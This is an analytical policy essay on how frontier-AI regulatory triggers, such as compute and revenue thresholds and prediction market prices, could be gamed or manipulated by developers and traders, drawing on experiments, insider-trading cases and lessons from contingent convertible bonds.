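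The Commission also accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true count is 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore report 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the 10^25 threshold, because the margin on that figure is 0.285 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable before training, when nobody knows the final count, but it is wider than the 7% gap between the earlier example and its threshold. Providers must document their assumptions, so a company that consistently chose the lowest plausible values would leave a record of it. A provider that notifies the Commission must describe its method and report the count to two significant figures. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to submit its calculation.

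The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The $500 million line

Revenue looks harder to dispute than compute, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. New York switched from compute costs to revenue. Its original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That test would have raised the same disputes about which costs to include.

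A company could try to avoid a revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small separate company. California and New York address this by including the revenue of all affiliates, meaning any business that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, even through intermediaries. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue whose parent has $900 million therefore exceeds the threshold. Both laws use gross revenue, so deducting expenses doesn't lower the total. New York also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should make it harder for formally separate companies to train a model together and each claim to be small.

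If a wealthy technology company paid for most of a laboratory's work in return for a minority stake, the affiliate rule wouldn't count the company's revenue unless the stake or the contract gave it control of the laboratory. New York requires large frontier developers that are privately held to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them, or did so in the previous five years. These statements would help investigators find such arrangements, but a company that considers itself too small to be covered doesn't file one.

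A company could also avoid the heavier duties without restructuring, because both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A start-up whose revenue grew from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not face those duties until January 2028. A laboratory with billions in investment would avoid them for as long as it sold nothing. Morrison Foerster notes that New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, so a company could be tempted to place some of its work with a university partner.

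A company is less likely to manipulate its revenue than its compute count. Keeping revenue below $500 million means turning away customers, and the largest developers are so far above that threshold that no plausible reorganisation would bring them under it. The risk is greater with a company that expects to finish the year slightly over the threshold, because it might delay a contract until January. Businesses respond to size thresholds in other fields. For example, some French companies stay just below 50 employees.

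California and New York make avoidance easier by applying the heavier duties only to developers that pass both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold, so a developer can escape them by staying below either one. Casper and colleagues recommend instead that cost and compute thresholds each trigger duties on their own. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required a model to pass two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators required both thresholds to protect small companies, but this means the heavier duties don't cover a dangerous model from a company with little revenue.

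### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it stays below the EU's compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's FAQ. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify the Commission, and can fine the developer.

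This power reduces the benefit of manipulating the compute count. A developer that cuts its training compute to 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations may still face the same duties if its model is very capable. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider can request a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can ask for an exemption, but it must prove its case and keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. It may accept that the model is no longer among the most advanced, because it judges this by a standard that changes over time.

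It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model, a power it has had since August 2025. As of April 2026, its answers to common questions explained the power but gave no example of its use, and the Commission could have used it after that. The natural place to check would be the up-to-date list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish, subject to trade secrets. If developers come to believe that the Commission won't use the power, it will no longer deter them from staying just below 10^25.

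### Looking for bunching

If developers were limiting their training runs to avoid legal duties, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Neither Casper and colleagues nor the critics of compute thresholds present data on this. Their arguments are about developers' incentives, and there is no established case of a developer shrinking a training run, or underreporting its compute, to stay below a legal threshold.

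Bunching would also be hard to detect. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish 0.9 × 10^26 from 1.1 × 10^26. There are also few models to examine. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year. At that rate, the largest runs go from 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 in about two months, so only a handful of models would fall in that range even without manipulation. Regulators have better data, but mostly about models above the threshold rather than just below it, because developers report their counts when they exceed the threshold.

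The incentives suggest that any bunching just below 10^26 is modest. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that stays below the threshold avoids little more than a short transparency report and incident reporting. A leading developer that cuts 7% from a training run gives up about 18 days of normal growth in compute, and its next model would probably cross the threshold anyway. The incentive to stay below is probably stronger at 10^25, where the duties are heavier and many smaller companies can afford to train a model with about that much compute.

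### A first filter, or an obsolete one

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is difficult to manipulate because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a less capable, and so less dangerous, model. They want regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. They think capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

They prefer a simple count and endorse the Frontier Model Forum's method. They would leave out everything after the original training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew. But they wrote before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In the example above, this reinforcement learning adds 21%. Heim and Koessler also cite research in which improvements after the main training run were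 worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one that used 10^26 or more, and counting the extra operations would barely change its total.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds were failing altogether. Companies generally want to grow, so staying small to avoid a rule based on size conflicts with their other interests. But they already want to spend less on compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. In Ball's view, the government would then have two bad options. It could keep raising the threshold so that only the largest companies are above it, while others soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or it could leave the threshold alone and eventually regulate much of the industry as computing becomes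 cheaper.

Some of Ball's evidence is weaker than it looks. One example is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a model that size trained on 18 times as much text would use just as much compute. OpenAI also never published GPT-4's size. Another example is merging open models to get a better one with very little new training. This doesn't get around the EU threshold, because the Commission adds up the compute used to train the merged models.

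The general argument has held up better. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that this happens but expect it to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the thresholds. They also see reasons to raise a threshold over time, because cheaper computing would otherwise bring more small companies under it. Officials and developers who lobby for a change therefore have respectable arguments for moving a threshold in either direction.

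Training compute also doesn't measure improvements made after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled when it was allowed to think for longer, with the same harness and training compute. As developers rely more on long reasoning and better tools, two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ more in what they can do.

Ball's position is close to Heim and Koessler's, despite their titles. Ball would still let governments use compute to decide who must report to them, which is much of what a first filter does. They disagree about whether to attach heavier duties to the number. If crossing a threshold only obliges a developer to submit a report and let officials test the model, the developer gains little by disputing the count, and a mistake in either direction is easy to correct. The EU attaches risk assessment and security duties directly to its threshold,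 so a poor count does more harm there, and the EU depends more on the Commission's willingness to designate models that fall below the threshold.

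## Manipulating prediction market prices

The European Commission decides whether to designate a model that stays below its compute threshold, and the developer counts the compute. If a trigger used a prediction market price instead, neither the Commission nor the developer would control the indicator, because the price comes from the trades of anyone who wants to bet. But anyone with enough money could move the price. Such triggers are only proposals, so the evidence on manipulation comes from laboratory games and from bets on elections, horse races and AI companies.

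### The cost of moving a price

A typical contract, or "yes share", pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If yes shares cost 50 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to profit by buying them, which raises their price. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% buys "no shares", which pay out if the event doesn't happen, and this lowers the price of yes shares.

On many exchanges traders post offers to buy and sell, and moving the price means buying up all the offers in between. Other markets use an automated market maker, a program that holds a reserve of shares and always quotes a price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe a common pricing method called the constant product rule. If the program holds y yes shares and n no shares, the price of a yes share is

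n/(n + y).

When the reserves hold 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price is 50%. If a trader pays x for yes shares, the program adds x shares of each kind to the reserves, then gives the trader yes shares until the product of the two reserves is back at 1,000 × 1,000.

To push the price to 80%, a trader has to leave the program with four times as many no shares as yes shares, which means 2,000 and 500. The trader therefore pays 1,000 and receives 1,500 yes shares. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 750 on average, so the trader expects to lose 250. The same calculation gives the cost of other moves:

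| Price moved from 50% to | Payment | Yes shares received | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 224.7 | 408 | 21 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

A manipulator's expected loss is 50 times as large for moving the price by 30 points as for moving it by 5. A manipulator loses very little by making a small distortion, as did the forecaster who shaded a probability, so a price trigger is most vulnerable when the unmanipulated price is already close to the threshold.

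These costs are proportional to the reserves. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $200 million if a trigger fired. The market would need reserves of about 40 billion shares of each kind for a 5-point push to cost that much in expected losses, or 800 million for a 30-point push.

However, the manipulator may have to pay more than once. When the price is at 80%, a trader who knows the true chance is 50% can pay 500 for 1,500 "no" shares and bring the price back down. Those shares are worth 750 on average, so the trader's expected profit is 250, which equals the manipulator's expected loss. If the manipulator restored the price every day for 30 days and someone corrected it every time, the expected loss would reach 7,500. How well a market resists manipulation therefore depends largely on whether other traders correct the price.

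### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a website where users create and bet on their own questions. It had about 10,000 active users, who bet with a play currency called Mana that they could buy with dollars and convert into donations to charity. Manifold's prices were well calibrated. For example, events priced at about 40% had happened about 40% of the time.

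Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did not trade. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Each market had at least ten traders, and 27 on average. Many of the questions were about AI.

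The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices in the yes and no groups. It then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later:

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the effect that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points, which excludes zero. In markets that were still open by then, the gap was 5.9 points. If upward and downward pushes had equal effects, which the data don't contradict, a single 5-point push still shifted the price by almost 3 points two months later. If a trigger used a 30-day average price to guard against sudden jumps, that average would still have moved by more than 3 points.

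Prices recovered faster in busier markets. A week after the bet, 33% of its effect had disappeared in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. About half had disappeared in markets with some trading in the day before the bet, compared with 19% in those without. The effect also faded faster, by 47% rather than 23%, when the same question was on Metaculus, a forecasting website where traders could see another forecast. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these characteristics was randomly assigned, so something else about those markets may explain the pattern. Still, every group the researchers examined showed both some correction and some lasting effect.

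Traders might care more when they can win real money. Manifold briefly offered markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could redeem for about a dollar per unit. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in 110 of these markets, up in some and down in others. The bets cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but throughout the six days of complete data, the average price stayed higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Among markets with recent trading, the two experiments had similar rates of recovery, so the faster correction may have come from busier markets rather than real money.

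Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also suspect that a much larger push would look suspicious and fade faster, but they did not test this.

### Why manipulators can improve a market

The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, has argued by contrast that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. In a 2009 theoretical paper, Hanson and Ryan Oprea added a manipulator to a standard model of trading. The manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. They can allow for the manipulator's average bias, so that bias doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading works like a subsidy. The manipulator buys at bad prices, which makes it more profitable to know the right one, so more people investigate, and the price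 can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. They gave some participants in a small market an extra reward for a higher price. Those participants offered more for the asset, but the others expected this and changed the prices at which they would trade. Prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

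An older field experiment also found that manipulation fades. In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. An experiment during the 2000 US presidential election also found no lasting effect on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. It consisted of only 15 bets on two related markets, so it could easily have missed a lasting effect.

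People have often tried to manipulate prediction markets, but few attempts have had clear results. American politicians in the early twentieth century bet on themselves to look like likely winners, and someone tried to manipulate a market on the 1999 Berlin state election. In 2012 a single trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the US presidential campaign. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi estimated that the trader lost about $4 million. Romney's price was higher on Intrade than on its competitor Betfair during those weeks, which suggests that the bets held it up. The trader may have wanted the campaign to look healthy or may simply have believed that Romney would win. Romney lost, so the case shows only that a determined person could distort a prominent market for two weeks at a cost that a presidential campaign could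 afford.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Racegoers have seen many similar races and roughly agree on what the odds should be, and they learn within minutes who was right. The laboratory participants knew that some of them had a reason to manipulate the price. Manifold's traders had no such warning, and a trader who treats a higher price as evidence that someone knows something may accept it instead of correcting it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices did not recover at all when traders based their beliefs entirely on the market price.

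The Manifold traders also had little to gain. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. Under the constant product rule, undoing the push would have earned a trader less than ten cents on average in a market that started at 50%. In an average Sweepcash market, it would have earned about 60 cents. Hanson's argument only works if the manipulator loses enough to attract informed traders, and ten cents is too little to justify researching a question. A bigger push would attract more of them, but someone who only needs to get past a nearby threshold can keep the push small.

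### Very large traders

A different problem in large markets is that one trader may bring more money than all the informed traders combined. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, and temporarily raised Trump's odds. This wasn't necessarily manipulation, since Trump won and a trader who thinks the price is too low will also push it up.

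*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a trader, known as a whale. In the model, 100 well-informed traders and a whale bet on an election, and the whale always values the contract 10 points too high. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a substantial error. The informed traders' average profits rose when the whale was present, which is the mechanism that Hanson and Oprea relied on.

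Smart and colleagues also showed mathematically that once the price has settled, its error equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. For example, if a whale has 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high, the price ends up 4 points too high.

By the same formula, a whale that doesn't mind losing money could distort the price with much less of it. If the true chance is 50% and the whale trades as if the event were certain, its error is 50 points, and a tenth of the money would move the price by 5 points. The 40% figure is therefore reassuring only about a whale that is mistaken, since a developer trying to avoid a trigger would be willing to pay for the distortion. Smart and colleagues did not model such outside motives. They found that strong herding, in which traders copy the market price, slows the recovery and can make the price swing back and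 forth.

They suggest limiting the size of trades or each trader's budget. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with such limits, like PredictIt, which allowed $3,500 per market in 2025. Its larger competitor Kalshi advertised in 2024 that individuals could trade up to $7 million per election contract and institutions up to $100 million, while Polymarket had no binding limit. A low limit restrains very large traders, but it also restricts informed traders who want to correct the resulting prices. A manipulator could get around the limit by using many accounts unless the exchange knew who owned them.

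### Changing the outcome

A trader can also manipulate the event instead of the price. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) notes that Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. A speaker needs only one sentence to settle a bet on whether they will say certain words. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reported that in September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, warned exchanges about such contracts and about contracts on whether a person will attend an event.

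*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market with two participants, Alice and Bob. Each has a private hint about the right answer and will cast a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first, at a starting price of 0.5, and Bob may trade after her. In one version, each earns a reward for reducing the squared error of the price.

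Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75 and plans to vote 1. If Bob raises the price to 1 and also votes 1, the contract pays 1 and Bob earns 0.0625, the squared error he removed (0.25²). If he instead lowers the price to 0.5 and votes 0, the contract pays 0.5 and he again earns 0.0625. At any price above 0.75, Bob would earn more by opposing Alice than by joining her, so she stops at 0.75 and earns 0.1875.

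When Bob goes along, the final price matches the outcome, so the market looks perfectly accurate even though the hints affected only Alice's choice of which way to push. If Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's hint is a 0, this collusion is the equilibrium unless Bob is about 95% certain to stay out of the market. The model is deliberately a worst case, since one vote in a large election hardly matters. It fits an AI developer better, because a few people there decide when to release a model or declare that it has crossed a threshold. For example, if a contract paid out when OpenAI rated a model Critical, OpenAI's leaders could bet on a date and then issue the rating that day.

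Markets on public leaderboards have the same weakness. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* reproduces the rules of a contract on which company would have the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon on November 30, 2025. If two companies tied, the first in alphabetical order won, so Google would have beaten xAI. The contract used scores without "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers), but Struct's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31* describes a similar contract that used scores with it. The two contracts' rules could therefore have produced different winners from the same leaderboard on the same day.

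Companies can influence these scores by publishing the best of many private variants. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists a contract on whether the next Claude Mythos model would debut with a score of at least 1,530. Selecting a variant this way could also decide that contract. There is no documented case of a company or its employees choosing a leaderboard entry to win a bet.

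Some traders can influence the number the exchange uses to settle a contract, so they don't need to influence the real event. Benzinga's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), which the outlet produced partly with AI tools, describes research suggesting that traders may buy Bitcoin in a contract's final seconds to raise the settlement price.

### Trading on secrets

Insiders can also profit from what they know without changing the event or trying to distort the price. Their trades can reveal secrets, but they usually make the price more accurate. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, exchanges have courted insiders for that accuracy.

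Military secrets are the clearest example. American prosecutors charged a special forces soldier with betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that the soldier turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). The soldier pleaded not guilty. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading across Polymarket's military contracts, and warned that fast traders can spot and copy such trades because the exchange publishes every trade under a pseudonym. A sudden price change could then alert the target of an attack, a risk that *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes as turning classified information into a public signal.

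The best-established case at an AI company is at OpenAI, which fired an employee who, according to an internal message from OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired reported the message in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes it. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

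In other cases, insider trading is only suspected. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. Unusual Whales, which tracks trades, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. According to an automated summary on Ground News, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Good timing doesn't prove insider trading, because people also guess from rumours and past release dates, and nobody hears about the accounts that guessed wrong.

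ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a Google security engineer in May 2026 with making more than $1 million by using inside information to bet on what people were searching for. The case concerned search data, not AI models. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

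Insider trading could make a safety trigger work better. If employees who had seen an alarming test result bet that their company would soon report a dangerous capability, the price would rise and the trigger might fire before any announcement. The company would lose control of a secret, perhaps one that also helps attackers, but the public would get an early warning.

But known insider trading also makes manipulation easier. If traders expect OpenAI's staff to bet on what they know, they may assume any large, well-timed bet reflects inside knowledge and copy it. A manipulator can imitate an insider at low cost by opening a new account and betting heavily just before an expected announcement. The copiers' bets then cause much of the price movement, and the manipulator can even profit by selling to them.

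### Regulation in 2026

Regulators and exchanges have focused on insider trading. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Polymarket has also added safeguards, and by August it had referred dozens of traders to the Justice Department, Tupikova reported.

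The legal theory behind many of these cases does little to protect a trigger. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* summarises the columnist Matt Levine's argument that insider trading law is about theft, not fairness. An employee who bets on an employer's secrets misuses the employer's property. A company that bet on its own unpublished test results would not be stealing from anyone, so on this view it would be harder to prosecute. American law separately prohibits manipulating the price of such contracts, but prosecutors would have to show that the company meant to distort the price.

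In June 2026 the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* proposed new rules on which contracts exchanges may offer. When a contract involves a listed activity, such as war or gaming, the CFTC would consider the risk of manipulation, the reliability of the settlement, information leaks and misuse by insiders, according to Akin's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*. Most contracts on AI models probably don't involve a listed activity, so this review would not cover them.

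A rule that the CFTC finalised in November may help more. Exchanges must collect data identifying traders in event contracts from January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Investigators could then check whether a run of bets came from a developer's staff, or whether twenty accounts belonged to one person. This would raise the chance of detection above the 20% in the earlier example. The rule would do little to expose someone who traded on a foreign exchange or through a friend, and such a trade could still move the American price, because traders compare prices across exchanges.

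### How thin the AI markets are

American exchanges handled more than $25 billion in trades in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026). The AI contracts that Struct lists are far smaller. The June 2026 figures for Anthropic and the data centre moratorium come from Struct's *Will Meituan have the #3 AI model at the end of December*.

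| Contract | Total trading volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | $1.96 million | Not listed |
| xAI has the best model at the end of November 2025 | $514,000 | 1,302 |
| A moratorium on AI data centres passes before 2027 | $132,000 | Not listed |
| The next Claude Mythos model debuts at 1,530 or more | $77,500 | Not listed |
| Microsoft has the top model on October 31, 2025 | $59,000 | 135 |

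These are selected examples, and their volumes overstate how hard the prices are to move. Volume counts a dollar again each time someone trades with it, but a manipulator only has to use up the offers available at the time. People can also inflate volume by trading with themselves to make a market look busy, which is called wash trading. Fortune (2024) reported that two research firms had found signs of extensive wash trading on Polymarket during the 2024 election.

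A whale could dominate these markets even if every dollar of volume were a separate dollar belonging to another trader. To hold 40% of the money, it would need two-thirds as much as everyone else combined, or about $39,000 in the Microsoft market and $1.3 million in the Anthropic one. Other traders might add money if the price were obviously wrong. But a developer facing a $200 million trigger could afford to lose the entire $1.3 million, and might get much of it back if the contract paid out.

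The busiest contracts are also the wrong ones for a safety trigger. They are bets on which company will lead a leaderboard in a few weeks, while a trigger would need the probability of a dangerous capability or a serious accident, perhaps years ahead. An earlier LessWrong post, *Proposal*, counted about 25 AI markets on Polymarket and found most of them uninteresting and all of them fairly illiquid. For a question about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Polymarket paid only $5 a day to traders who kept offers open.

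More interest in AI may not solve this. *How AI will save prediction markets* explains that gamblers prefer quick results, while informed traders avoid markets where everyone else is informed too. Prediction markets also lack the savers and people seeking insurance who keep other financial markets active. Few traders will therefore tie up their money for five years waiting for a serious question to resolve.

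One remedy is to subsidize the markets. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh propose that AI companies, large technology companies and philanthropists fund markets on the effects of AI, with questions that people can research and whose answers would help someone make a decision. A subsidy makes research more profitable and manipulation more expensive. However, if the prices were also used to trigger commitments, the AI companies would be funding an indicator that could restrict them, and they could influence which questions the markets covered and how much money each one got.

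Suppose donors gave a market reserves of 1 million yes shares and 1 million no shares, at a cost of $1 million. Pushing the price from 50% to 55% would then take $105,500 and lose about $5,000 on average. Pushing it to 80% would take $1 million and lose $250,000. Those sums would probably deter a campaigner or a prankster, and the possible profit would give informed traders a reason to watch the price. But they wouldn't deter a developer with $200 million at stake. Even if informed traders corrected a 30-point push every day for a month, the developer's expected loss would be only $7.5 million. Officials could reasonably use prices in today's AI markets as a reason to look more closely at a risk, but these markets are far too thin for a price alone to trigger an expensive duty.

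## Forecasts and prices that change the policy they predict

A market too large for anyone to manipulate can still fail as a trigger, because its traders know that officials will act on the price. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it orders a pause in AI development. The government has promised to order the pause if the market price implies at least a 10% chance of the disaster.

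If the price is 20%, the government orders the pause, which lowers the true chance to 2%, so traders sell. If the price falls to 2%, the government does nothing, the true chance is 20%, and traders buy. No other price can be accurate either, because the true chance is 2% at any price of 10% or more and 20% at any price below 10%.

This problem arises only if the pause works well. If the pause reduced the risk only to 12%, a price of 12% would trigger the pause and also be correct. But if a pause removes nine-tenths of any risk, there is no consistent price for any underlying risk between 10% and 100%, which is the range the trigger is meant for.

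A real price would probably stay near 10% while traders guessed what officials would do. If traders thought a pause was 56% likely, the price would be about 10%, since 0.56 × 2% + 0.44 × 20% is 9.9%. An underlying risk of 50% would produce the same price if they thought a pause was 89% likely, so officials could learn very little about the danger from the price.

A trader who gives a useful warning may also lose money. Suppose someone discovers the 20% risk when the price is 5% and buys contracts until the price reaches 10%. The government then orders the pause, and the contracts, which cost at least 5 cents each, fall to 2 cents. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models this kind of government and finds that learning from prices can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know.

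### What officials need to know already

This problem arises in monetary policy when a central bank adjusts its policy to keep private forecasts of inflation on target. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) found that if the bank targets the forecasts strictly, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, a state in which people's forecasts are right on average once everyone, including the bank, has responded to them. Under more general rules based on forecasts, there may be many such equilibria. They concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

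*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models how much officials need to know. An official might want to rescue a company only if its shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and the rescue might add $10 to their value. A price of $55 could then mean either that the shares are worth $55 without help or that they are worth $45 and traders expect a rescue.

The official needs an independent estimate to tell these cases apart. An estimate that is always within $4 of the truth can't fit both $45 and $55, but if it can be off by $6, an estimate of $50 fits both. When the official's information is poor enough, the model has no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading. This happens even though the traders in the model know the company's condition perfectly, so the price can't replace the official's own information. A regulator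 that knows little about what happens inside AI companies therefore can't make up for it by watching a market.

Committing to a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem either. An official who promises to act based only on the price of one security will make the wrong decision over a range of cases at least as wide as the effect of the rescue, which is $10 in the example.

A second market can help, with a contract that pays out if the official intervenes. In the disaster example, let P be the price of the disaster and Q the price of a pause. If a pause removes nine-tenths of the risk, the risk without one is

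P/(1 − 0.9Q).

A disaster price of 2% implies an underlying risk of 20% if traders are sure there will be a pause, and of 2% if they are sure there won't be one. Officials can pause in the first case and not in the second, and the price will be accurate in both. Bond and colleagues prove that such a market produces the decision the official wants, however poor the official's own information, as long as everyone can verify whether the intervention happened.

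However, officials would need to know how well a pause works, and a manipulator could target the pause price as well as the disaster price. If a developer pushed the pause price to zero while the disaster price stayed at 2%, the underlying risk would appear to be 2%. Unless other traders raised the disaster price in time, there would be no pause and the developer would win its bets against one.

### Bonds that turn into shares

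Banking regulators came close to adopting price triggers after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Contingent convertible bonds are loans to a bank that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble, so that investors rather than taxpayers absorb the losses. Several academics wanted the conversion to depend on the bank's share price, because managers could manipulate accounting ratios and those ratios had given no warning at many troubled banks.

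*On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) gives an example of how this could go wrong. A bank has one share, owes $90 to ordinary lenders and $10 to holders of a convertible bond, and must convert the bond if the share price falls to $5.

Suppose the bank's assets are worth $104 and the bond converts into one new share. Without conversion, the original share is worth $104 − $90 − $10 = $4, so the bond should convert. After conversion, two shares divide $104 − $90 = $14 and are worth $7 each, so the bond should not have converted. As in the disaster example, no share price is consistent with the decision it triggers.

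Now suppose the assets are worth $106 and the bond converts into three shares. Without conversion, the share is worth $6, which is above the trigger. With conversion, $16 is split among four shares, so each is worth $4, which is below the trigger. Either price is therefore consistent with the conversion decision it leads to. Bondholders prefer the lower price because conversion gives them $12 worth of shares instead of $10 in cash, while the original shareholder prefers the higher price because conversion leaves them with $4 instead of $6. Bondholders could therefore sell borrowed shares to push the price down, force a conversion, and use their new shares to replace the borrowed ones.

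In 1994 and 1995, investors fought over a price trigger in this way. Some options on Venezuelan government bonds paid out if the bonds' price rose to a certain level. According to Sundaresan and Wang, who cite a report in the Economist, the fund that owned the options bought bonds to push the price up, while the investment bank that had sold them tried to hold it down. At the height of the fight, about a fifth of the bonds were traded and prices rose by 10%.

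Converting the bond into two shares would avoid both problems in the example, because two shares at the $5 trigger price are worth $10, the same as the bond. But conversion would then not punish shareholders, and many supporters of these bonds wanted that punishment to discourage banks from taking excessive risks.

The published version, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), turned this into a general requirement that investors not expect conversion to transfer any value. In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates the 2015 paper's first theorem. In their model, the share can have a single consistent price even if conversion favours bondholders. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* also finds a single equilibrium when investors have private information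 about the bank's assets.

The problem of two prices is therefore less general than Sundaresan and Wang believed, though their arithmetic still holds for a single date. The correction concerns terms that favour bondholders. It does not affect the first example, where conversion favours the shareholder and no price is consistent. By late 2011, no bank had issued a bond with a share price trigger. Lloyds used an accounting ratio as its trigger, and Credit Suisse used a ratio combined with the discretion of Swiss regulators.

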